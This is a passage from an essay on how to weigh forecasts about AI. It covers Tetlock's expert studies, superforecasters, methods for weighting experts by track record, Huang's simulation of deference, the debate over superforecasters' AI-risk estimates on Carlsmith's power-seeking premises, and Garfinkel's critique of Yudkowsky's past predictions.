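Much of the case comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism to predict events inside and outside their own fields. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts. Both counts are probably right, because each forecast contained three ratings. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

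Tetlock then looked for traits that correlated with accuracy. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to it. Fame had the strongest relation of these background traits, a mild negative one, but it was not significant either. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, and moderates did somewhat better than extremists. Style of thinking was the best predictor. Experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than those who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs. If the same holds for AI, trusting the expert who appears most often in the news won't make a novice more accurate and may make her less so.

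Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts clearly outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful, so the study does not show that knowledge is useless. Beyond that level, more experience did not help, and the experts did no better in their own fields than outside them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock gave serious overconfidence as his main finding. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it "a somewhat dangerous misreading" to say the book justified ignoring experts on the consequences of Brexit, a view he associated with the comedian John Cleese and the politician Michael Gove.

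Even if credentials are a poor guide, past accuracy did predict later accuracy in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for the IARPA tournament and named a new top 2% as superforecasters each year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. At that correlation, someone who finished two standard deviations better than average would be expected to finish 1.3 better the next year. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. With enough forecasters, some will do well by luck and should fall back towards the average the following year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters defied this expected fall two years in a row, across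 hundreds of questions.

Those figures probably overstate how much of the accuracy was individual skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the organisers put each year's superforecasters into teams for the next year, with special forums for working together. Some of their continued success may have come from good teammates, but they had earned the title before joining these teams. The project's best Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.53 for guessing, on the convention that doubles yes/no scores. Slate Star Codex also reports that the superforecasters did 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information, though few outsiders can check a comparison with secret forecasts.

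The tournament's questions also suited this kind of test unusually well. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy (2021)*, they covered several domains and concerned events a few weeks to several months away. A forecaster could build a long record within a year, which nobody can do with questions about 2050.

### Turning scores into weights

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but he offered no procedure for using them. Herrmann finds one in a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Instead of picking one expert, the novice averages the experts' forecasts, giving more weight to those who have done better so far.

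In the most common version, every expert starts with the same weight. For each question, the novice:

1. collects a probability from every expert;
2. multiplies each probability by that expert's weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight, which gives her own forecast;
3. waits for the outcome and calculates each expert's loss, a penalty that grows with the error, such as the Brier score;
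4. multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), and starts again with the next question.

The number η (eta) sets how quickly she adjusts the weights. At zero they never change, and at a very high value she follows whichever expert is ahead at the moment.

A small example uses logarithmic loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, and sets η to 1. Multiplying a weight by e^(−loss) is then the same as multiplying it by the probability the expert gave to what happened. Expert A makes bold forecasts, while expert B says 60% on each of the first three questions. The table shows each expert's weight as a share of the total weight.

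| Question | A says | B says | Pooled forecast | Outcome | A's weight afterwards | B's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | yes | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | | | |

A gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.024. B gave them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.144. Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives A a weight of 0.14 and B a weight of 0.86. When A next says 90% and B says 50%, the pooled forecast is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.5, or about 0.56. A still has some influence and could regain more by forecasting well.

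A's weight depends heavily on the choice of loss. Most of A's fall came from the third question, where a confident forecast was wrong. With the Brier score in place of logarithmic loss, and η still at 1, A would have kept 0.34 of the weight after the same three questions. Under logarithmic loss, an expert who gives an event zero probability loses all weight if it happens, and no later success can restore it. By choosing a loss, the novice therefore decides how harshly to treat a bad miss, which the mathematics does not settle.

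### What the guarantee covers

The method is attractive because it mathematically guarantees that, for M experts and T questions, the novice's average loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most a term proportional to √(ln M / T). She does not need to know in advance who the best expert is. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent has chosen to mislead her.

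Going from ten experts to a thousand multiplies the term √(ln M / T) by only about 1.7, so admitting cranks and dissenters along with everyone else does little harm. Halving the term takes four times as many questions. With ten experts and 100 questions, it is 0.15, which is large given that answering 50% every time earns a Brier score of 0.25. With 10,000 questions, it is 0.015. These are worst cases, and Herrmann expects real results to be better, since outcomes are not usually arranged to fool the forecaster.

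The guarantee as stated requires a loss with an upper limit. The Brier score has one but logarithmic loss does not, so the guarantee does not cover the example with A and B, though a separate and stronger result does. The pooled forecasts gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.70, 0.43 and 0.28, which multiply to 0.084, the average of A's 0.024 and B's 0.144. The average of two positive numbers is always at least half the larger one, so the novice's total loss can exceed the better expert's by at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many questions there are. Here the difference was 0.54. For M experts the limit is ln M.

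Even a weighting scheme that matches the best expert will do badly if every expert does badly. If everyone on a panel gives 5% to something that then happens, the weighted average is also 5%. No weighting scheme can move towards a forecast that nobody made, which is a reason to include people with unusual views from the start.

Herrmann argues that dissenters should welcome the arrangement because all experts begin with equal weight, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a minority gains influence if its predictions come true. His example is climate science, where most researchers agree but many people distrust them. Each side believes its own experts will predict better, so each has a reason to accept scoring. The same reasoning applies to those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and those who expect slow change, as long as both are willing to make numerical predictions.

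An expert could forecast honestly until she has a high weight and then lie to steer a decision. Herrmann replies that she would have a reason not to lie, since she would expect it to lower her weight. Researchers have worked out the most damaging strategies for a malicious expert, but only for one who knows the true outcome beforehand. Herrmann's reply is weaker when the expert cares about only one decision, such as a single law on AI, because she has no use for her weight afterwards.

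### Which conditions does AI forecasting meet?

Like any use of track records, the method needs outcomes that the novice can check, so it can't score forecasts of extinction by 2100. Herrmann suggests replacing disputed theories with their observable consequences, such as asking about storm frequency and average temperature instead of whether climate change is real. Someone who publicly denies climate change could still earn weight by forecasting temperature accurately. Likewise, a researcher who thinks AGI is a meaningless idea can forecast how AI systems will score on a programming test, and we can compare her accuracy with that of people who expect AGI in two years. But these questions will settle their disagreement only if the two sides expect different results in the near future, and the cruxes in FRI's 2023 project suggest that they often don't.

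The method also needs many questions. For the XPT's 169 participants and the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, √(ln M / T) would be 0.37, which is more than the Brier score of someone who always says 50%. The guarantee is therefore not useful at that size, although weighting might still help in practice. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. If one new model beats every earlier score, a forecaster who expected fast progress may be right on twenty questions for a single reason. The guarantee on the novice's score holds despite this correlation, but she would be wrong to treat the twenty correct answers as independent evidence of skill.

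The hardest condition to meet may be that every expert forecast every question. LEAP comes close, since its panelists answer the same surveys. On Metaculus, users choose which questions to answer, so two people's records may cover quite different events. Public commentators mostly give no probabilities. Metaculus has pages that collect public figures' predictions and place them beside related questions, but those questions may not match the predictions exactly. These pages help hold people to account, but they can't supply the number that a weighting formula needs.

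Forecasts about AI may also change what happens. If a panel gives a high probability of a serious accident, companies may take precautions that prevent it, and the forecasters will then look wrong. Herrmann recognises this problem for policy in general. He suggests asking each expert for two forecasts, one assuming the policy goes ahead and one assuming it does not. Only one can be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, and he leaves open how well the method would work on such pairs.

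Finally, scoring experts requires deciding which questions belong in the same record. Herrmann imagines a politician whose favoured experts are good at predicting military and cyber events but bad at predicting environmental ones. She can give them a high weight on the environment too by grouping all three subjects as "security". Keeping a separate weight for each subject prevents this but leaves fewer questions for each weight. In AI forecasting, a combined record of test scores, elections and wars is longer than a record of AI questions alone, which is more relevant but still short.

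### How much do performance weights gain?

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risks such as nuclear accidents, developed a method that doesn't require waiting for a long track record. He gives experts test questions from their field along with the questions he wants answered. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one, so the truth should fall within that range nine times in ten.

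The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do this badly by chance. If the truth falls inside nine of an expert's ten ranges, the result gives no reason to doubt her calibration. If it falls inside only four, she was probably overconfident, because an expert with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight with ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight and sets the weight to zero if her calibration score is below a threshold. As a result, many panels rely on only a few of their members.

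Cooke and his collaborators have mostly found that these weights beat equal weights. In the fairest comparisons, researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the pooled answers on the rest, because using the same questions for both makes the weights look better than they are. For AI, an organiser could write test questions about results that a laboratory has measured but not released. It is much harder to find a question with a known answer that resembles a question about how AI will have changed the economy by 2050.

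For years, Metaculus calculated both a Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by their past performance, and a Community Prediction, which did not. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107, about 1% better than the unweighted version's 0.108. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024, so visitors now see a forecast that isn't weighted by past accuracy.

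The gain was larger on AI questions. In an earlier tally of Metaculus's public record, the weighted prediction scored 0.128 at resolution on 46 AI questions, compared with 0.198 for the community. A year before resolution, the scores were 0.107 and 0.254, but on only 13 questions. The community's score a year out was no better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus's broader analysis of its AI forecasts found that both predictions clearly beat naive baselines, so the poor result on those 13 questions should not be treated as typical of the whole record.

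Even the large gains can't be credited to weights alone, because the weighted prediction also corrected users' calibration and extremised the result, pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. Extremising makes sense because if several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, someone with all their evidence would usually be more confident than any of them. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the size of the push should depend on how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are. Extremising could improve a crowd's score even if everyone in it had the same weight.

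A simpler way to use records is to keep the best forecasters and ignore the rest. A Metaculus employee tried this in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, using 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The employee selected the 5 to 30 users who had the best reputations before each question opened, and compared their median forecast with the medians of the remaining users and of the whole crowd. The top five always did worse on average than the remaining users. The top 30 did better than the remaining users on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but no selected group clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the users with the worst reputations also made the crowd slightly less accurate, perhaps because many of them were new rather than bad. The weighted prediction, which included everyone, beat the other methods most of the time.

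The author links the result to the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that a plain average is often hard to beat with weights estimated from past data. To see why, suppose two forecasters have independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 for the better one and 1.5 for the other. Equal weights give their average an error of 0.625. The ideal weights, 60% and 40%, reduce it to 0.60, only 4% lower. If the organiser reverses those weights because of a short, unrepresentative record, the error rises to 0.70, 12% worse than with equal weights. Weighting improves the forecast when forecasters differ greatly in skill and their records are long enough to show it.

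The employee's test also has limits. The reputation score rewarded participation as well as accuracy, and a small group's forecasts go stale on long questions while a large crowd keeps producing new ones. A commenter cited a 2014 study of 90 data sets in which a small selected crowd did slightly better than the whole crowd. Selected forecasters who work purposefully and for pay may also do better than volunteers picked out afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's tests of forecasting bots, places the platform's Pro forecasters ahead of the bots and the bots close to the Community Prediction. This suggests that the Pros also outperform the open crowd, but Metaculus chooses them by several criteria, so their edge does not measure the value of selecting on past scores alone.

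### When everyone follows the best record

The discussion so far has assumed that experts form their opinions separately and a listener combines them. In a real community, forecasters also read one another, and they pay most attention to those who have been right. Huang's *Track Records* uses a simulation to show that this can make the group less accurate and hide its best members, even when all members can see each other's complete and correctly scored records.

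Huang's agents estimate how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and each agent tosses the coin once per round. Before each toss, an agent's beliefs imply a probability of heads, and the running average of the Brier scores for these predictions is that agent's public track record. Huang separately scores the agents' beliefs about the coin against the true answer, which she knows and they don't.

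The agents differ in three ways:

- Each makes random errors when she updates on a toss, and some make larger errors than others.
- Each gives a different weight, anywhere from 0 to 100%, to her own evidence as opposed to other agents' opinions.
- Each consults a different share of the community, from the top 5% to the top half, ranked by track record. In a group of 30, an agent who consults the top 20% averages the beliefs of six others.

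Agents see the conclusions of those they consult but not the tosses behind them, so they can't tell whether six similar opinions come from six sets of evidence or from one.

Huang compares two conditions. In the baseline, agents rank one another by track record but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the testimony condition, they also move towards the beliefs of the agents they rank highest. She runs each condition for 100 rounds and averages over 600 runs. She measures how accurate the agents' beliefs are and how closely an agent's recognition in the community matches her accuracy, on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. Recognition depends on how many others consult an agent and on how good those others are at choosing whom to consult.

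In the baseline, recognition is almost unrelated to accuracy at first, but the two soon become strongly correlated as the records grow. In the testimony condition, the correlation stays much weaker and the agents' average accuracy is lower, so the community does worse with access to the best performers' opinions than if everyone had ignored them. The results were much the same with runs longer than 100 rounds, different starting beliefs, and a different scoring rule.

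Early luck can give a mistaken agent the best record. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first three tosses will all be heads in about 22% of cases, and an agent who believes the chance of heads is 80% will then have a better record than one who correctly believes it is 60%. Others start to consult her and move towards her mistaken belief. By the time the records contain enough tosses to expose the mistake, the agents' beliefs are so similar that their scores hardly differ.

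Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. An agent who says 40% will have a Brier score 0.09 worse, on average, than one who says 70%, and it takes about 37 tosses to distinguish that gap from chance at two standard errors. In Huang's own example, the agents say 70% and 72%, so the expected difference is only 0.0004, and it would take about 8,400 tosses to detect it as clearly. Convergence thus makes it harder to identify the best agent from track records. It also makes doing so less important, since the other agents are nearly as good, but that doesn't help if they have all converged on a poor answer.

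Huang tests her explanation by changing one thing at a time. In the first variant, agents wait until the 51st round before they consult anyone. The correlation between recognition and accuracy then jumps to the baseline's level, before declining as the agents' beliefs converge. Accuracy improves greatly because the agents now follow others with established track records. In the second variant, half the agents choose whom to consult at random. This reduces the early leaders' influence and improves both measures, but by less, because some agents now listen to others with bad records. Waiting worked better than random choice in every setting she tried.

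Neither remedy is easy to apply outside a simulation. Choosing experts at random helps the community only if some members accept worse advice, and each of them would do better to consult the experts with the best records and let others choose at random. Waiting requires many outcomes, which can be slow or expensive to obtain.

A rival model by Bruner and Holman (2022), which Huang discusses, gives more hopeful results. Its agents learn from experience whom to consult and whether to consult anyone, and the reliable ones end up gathering evidence while the unreliable ones listen to them. Huang attributes the difference partly to speed, since these agents change their habits gradually and sample many sources before settling. They also learn only about the people they have consulted, whereas agents in Huang's model can see a ranking of the whole community. A public leaderboard is closer to Huang's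 model in this respect.

Her result is compatible with the guarantee for prediction with expert advice. That guarantee ensures only that Herrmann's novice, who is outside the group, does nearly as well as its best member. If the experts have been copying an early leader, the novice will still do nearly as well as the best of them, but that expert may be less accurate than the best would have been had they worked separately. How well scoring works therefore depends on what the forecasters could see when they made their forecasts.

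Some forecasting communities already limit this. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't pull later ones towards them. XPT participants forecast alone before joining teams. An organiser could go further and ask each person for two credences, a personal one for scoring and an all-things-considered one for decisions. That would preserve the differences that made Huang's baseline so good at identifying accurate agents, but forecasters who have read one another's essays can't easily report what they would have thought without them.

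Huang warns against applying results from a simple model directly to real research. People forecasting AI can explain their reasons to one another, unlike the agents in her coin model, and a good explanation may expose a lucky guess. But her agents had an easier task. They all worked on one unchanging question, and the patient ones waited for 50 outcomes before trusting anyone's record. After three years, the XPT had 38 outcomes, drawn from several unrelated subjects.

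## The view that knowledge of AI outweighs a general forecasting record

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about elections, wars and diplomacy. Anyone who gives their views on AI extra weight is assuming that their skill carries over. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks there is little reason to assume this. In a forum discussion, he argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should cause "basically no update", meaning that they should barely change what someone already believes.

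### Four reasons to defer to someone

Larsen does not object to all deference. He gives four good reasons for it:

- **A good record in the exact domain.** People with sound views in their own field often have crazy ones outside it.
- **Strong selection for being right.** Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because others can check such claims and the profession selects people who get them right. He would trust engineers on how cars work for the same reason, but he trusts philosophers and sociologists less because their claims are harder to verify.
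- **Good arguments.** If someone regularly changes your mind with arguments you can check, you can reasonably accept her conclusions even where you can't follow every step.
- **Much greater intelligence, combined with honesty.** Larsen notes that this can fail, since many of the cleverest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

In his view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI tests. In an open contest to forecast AI in 2025, the leading entrants he recognised were specialists in AI risk, though he admits he was more likely to recognise such people. He also doubts that superforecasters would have predicted AI companies' revenue well, but knows of no systematic forecasts that would confirm this.

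He considers the selection much weaker than in mathematics or physics. Another participant guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time, because the title goes to the best of the few people who make a hundred forecasts. Nobody has tested that guess. As for intelligence, Larsen sees no more reason to defer to a superforecaster than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

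He bases his judgement of their arguments on conversations with a few superforecasters. He found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about AI, and their main argument was that new technologies have rarely threatened extinction.

### Does skill at geopolitics transfer?

A participant in Larsen's discussion argued that the value of specialist knowledge depends on the question. He said nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move in a chess game, although choosing a move is a kind of forecast. He placed chess at one end of a range and geopolitics at the other, and did not know where long-range AI questions belong.

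There are reasons to put them nearer to chess. Most adults have followed politics in the news for years and understand it passably, but few understand AI as well. Wars and elections also have clear precedents to count, while many AI questions concern systems that nobody has built.

Even in geopolitics, the evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is weaker than people often suppose. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the main study behind this claim combined the two groups' forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts with its own algorithm, while the experts' forecasts came from a prediction market with little trading. Some of the gap may therefore come from the better method of combining forecasts.

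The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range questions or to unprecedented events. Astral Codex Ten observed that in the institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, for example on global warming, but diverged on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Past outcomes are least helpful on those subjects for deciding which group to believe.

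### Habits that suit short-range questions

Forecasters who do well on short-range questions could even learn habits that harm their long-range forecasts. Sempere (2023), a member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, argues this in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, which they can't do often with questions that take decades to resolve. From questions that resolve soon, they learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. This lesson may mislead them about the next thirty years, and forecasters who absorbed it as an intuition may not notice they are relying on it.

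Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great pandemic each year. One forecaster predicts 2% every year and another predicts zero. Each year without a pandemic adds 0.0004 to the first forecaster's total Brier score and nothing to the second's. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster has the better record until a pandemic occurs, despite being wrong about the risk. The chance of no pandemic in twenty years is about two-thirds. A pandemic at any time in the first 99 years would put the accurate forecaster ahead, but a listener may need to choose between them long before one occurs.

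The evidence on long-range accuracy is thin and mixed. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious, apart from some lucky hits. A later study of his, which Sempere also cites, found a respectable Brier score of 0.07 for experts' 25-year forecasts, but these concerned political conditions that change slowly. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn much from past exercises because many forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and most had no simple baseline for comparison. This evidence weakens the case for superforecasters on long-range questions, but it doesn't establish a track record for AI specialists.

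Sempere also cites a review of past futurists by the software engineer Dan Luu, which gives Larsen's view some support. Luu found that the relatively accurate futurists had deep knowledge of their subject. Those who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, even when the ideas were right. An AI specialist could belong to either group, depending on whether her forecasts come from close study of the systems or from one theory about intelligence. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, failed to predict the rise of large language models despite its long study of AI.

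Sempere describes what he calls a Faustian bargain for someone with money to spend on forecasts. The buyer asks people both short- and long-range questions about AI, then weights their long-range answers by their short-range accuracy. Sempere thinks this might still be worth doing if the other methods are bad enough. He expects forecasting to do worse than trusting a brilliant theorist who understands how AI will develop, but probably better than trusting pundits. A novice who could tell such a theorist from a pundit would have little need for the accuracy scores.

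### Did the superforecasters know the arguments?

A former Metaculus employee supported Larsen, citing conversations about AI risk with superforecasters and professional forecasters through work. Many of them, the former employee said, knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might be transformative or dangerous, and had no interest in engaging with them. In reply to an objection that the forecasters might simply disagree, the former employee said that disagreeing would mean understanding the arguments and having answers to them, and that the forecasters had not shown either in these conversations.

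Low pay may be part of the reason. Sempere points out that platforms pay forecasters little or nothing, and that Metaculus's scoring encouraged people to answer many questions, which left little time for each. One participant in the 2022 tournament denied that most of its superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth.

A project by Good Judgment Inc produced evidence that outsiders can check. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review it. Twenty-one superforecasters, including ten whom the project labelled AI experts, answered the project's questions separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone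 could revise their forecasts until May 2023.

Carlsmith compares superforecasters' answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His original report has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
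| It is possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
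| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

On the first three premises, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. Multiplying their final medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with 21% from his numbers. The last three premises give 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for him, a fiftyfold difference. (These products are only a rough guide, since multiplying all six medians gives the superforecasters 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%.) Their low overall figure therefore came mostly from doubting that failures would become very large and that humanity would fail to contain them, not from thinking that AI would stay weak or that safe systems would be easy to build.

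Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the superforecasters' low estimates well either. In the first round, the ten AI experts had a median overall estimate of about 0.15%, while the eight other superforecasters who gave a single figure had a median of about 0.35%. Both groups are small, and the AI experts' estimates ranged from practically zero to 15%, so the difference between the medians means little. But if unfamiliarity with AI were keeping superforecasters' estimates down, the AI experts should have given clearly higher ones.

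Seventeen of the reviews are public, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. One participant in Larsen's discussion did, and thought an answer on the $1 trillion premise was obviously crazy. Carlsmith was more respectful, but the written arguments had not persuaded him much. He noted that forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, a skill that might not show in their writing. If so, a reader who trusts only the superforecasters with persuasive essays could overlook some of the best forecasters.

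Other well-informed forecasters reached quite different conclusions. Most members of Samotsvety had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. According to Sempere, its members expect more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections and says this gave it a tilt towards effective altruism. The views on AI attributed to superforecasters therefore depend partly on who chooses the superforecasters.

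A listener who decides to trust people who know AI still has to choose which of them to believe, because their estimates can differ widely. Twelve other people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads Larsen's organisation, gave 65%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for predicting very fast AI progress, gave 0.5%.

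### How much should their disagreement count?

Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat, for a reason that also applies to Larsen. If higher numbers from superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers must make him less worried. Otherwise he would be counting only the evidence that supports his view. The size of the change depends on what he expected. Suppose he started at 5% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would give a lower number. If a higher number would have raised his estimate to 9%, a lower one should reduce it to 4%, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. A disagreement that someone fully expected should change her mind very little. "Basically no update" could therefore be right for someone who had already allowed for the superforecasters' scepticism, but a newcomer has not done that.

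### What AI specialists have no record in

Larsen's main critic accepted that superforecasters' poor results on AI tests should count against them, and even that people should move towards the views of Larsen and several others who had been more accurate. But the critic questioned how far they should move, because AI's effects depend on what the systems can do, how they are regulated and how quickly businesses adopt them. Nobody has a proven record in all of these, and a "domain expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject.

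In another discussion, a defender of superforecasters argued that extinction by AI would require some kind of struggle with humanity, and that software researchers have no special knowledge of how such a struggle would go or what future weapons could do. Carlsmith's results strengthen this argument, since the largest gaps concerned how much damage AI systems would do and whether people could stop them. But if future systems far surpass human abilities, past conflicts between people may be a poor guide, and how far they will surpass us is again a question about AI.

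The critic also denied that beating superforecasters on test scores validates a whole worldview, and wished someone would work through the mathematics. Suppose a novice gives a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and very dangerous, 30% that it is fast but manageable, and 50% that it is slow. Test scores then rise in a way that is four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. Her probabilities become 32%, 48% and 20%. She should now listen more to people who predicted fast progress, but she still considers fast, manageable progress one and a half times as likely as fast, dangerous progress. To change that ratio, she would need evidence that helps distinguish between the two, such as how AI systems behave when they have a chance to gain power.

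### Is Larsen's argument circular?

The critic called it somewhat circular for Larsen to dismiss superforecasters' views because their arguments seem weak to him, since he and they disagree about what good reasoning about AI looks like. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's work similarly judged forecasters against his own views. His estimate of the yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war was about 600,000 times lower than that of the tournament's superforecasters, so he saw little reason to trust the tournament's forecasters on AI. Anyone with a firm opinion can use this method to disqualify any panel that disagrees.

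Larsen replied that he was not rejecting outside views in favour of detailed arguments. He thinks the main task is to choose the right comparison, and that AI is more like a new species than an ordinary technology. He agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss the superforecasters', but denied that this was circular. He said one proper reason to defer to people is that they make arguments one can recognise as correct, and the superforecasters had not made such arguments to him. They might still deserve deference for other reasons, which he had considered separately.

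This answer is fair, because people can only judge an argument using their own understanding. But it limits what the argument can prove, since a superforecaster who finds Larsen's comparison with a new species unconvincing can dismiss him in the same way. A record of resolved questions depends less on either person's opinion of AI than his other three grounds do, so his case against superforecasters is strongest when it relies on their scores.

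### Say what you think yourself

Larsen would like people to defer less in general, even to those who deserve it. He argues that when everyone adjusts towards everyone else, fewer people produce new ideas and whole groups can end up following a few early opinions, as the agents did in Huang's simulation. Beliefs also become vaguer as they pass from person to person, and people who adopt a belief can't justify it as clearly as the person who thought of it. He therefore recommends that people state their personal credences. He accepts that these may be less accurate on average, but thinks listeners would learn more from them.

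The critic replied that personal credences can carry groupthink too, since a community influences which objections its members look for and what they find plausible to begin with. The critic also thought people are too quick to conclude that they should trust themselves when there is no clear expert. When knowledge is unreliable, an individual's own theory is unreliable as well, and several partly independent opinions will probably do better than one.

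The critic suggested a compromise close to the one Scott Alexander proposed after the 2022 tournament, in which people argue from the inside view but let the outside view influence practical decisions. This keeps most of what Larsen wants from public discussion, because his argument for stating personal credences is about what people should say. His argument doesn't show that they should ignore superforecasters when deciding what to believe.

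## The view that original thinkers keep their weight after failed predictions

People who follow Larsen's advice and state their own views, without adjusting them towards anyone else's, will sometimes be conspicuously wrong. The best-known argument about how much credibility they should then lose concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the case that AI could wipe out humanity, but he has also made dramatic predictions that failed. In spring 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity", because AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone.

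### Garfinkel's charge

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to other smart people who have thought about it for a long time. He worried most about newcomers, who may follow the most famous person without knowing how widely opinions vary. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, so he still took the danger seriously.

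Two of his examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless someone built a superintelligent AI first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The team began designing a programming language called Flare for this purpose. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.

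The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing a program that could improve its own code and would soon become powerful enough to take over the world, a scenario both men called "FOOM". Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks the evidence since then favors Hanson, because recent progress has depended on huge amounts of both. He also found Yudkowsky's reasons weak. One was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a mind may not need much code, but a short program can still need an enormous computer.

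This example is less clear-cut than the other two. Garfinkel writes in his main text that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to a footnote, Hanson brought up that number, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected reaching the critical point to take some years. Garfinkel replies that the forecast would still be extreme at ten orders of magnitude and with some delay. That is true, but nobody yet knows how the final stretch will go.

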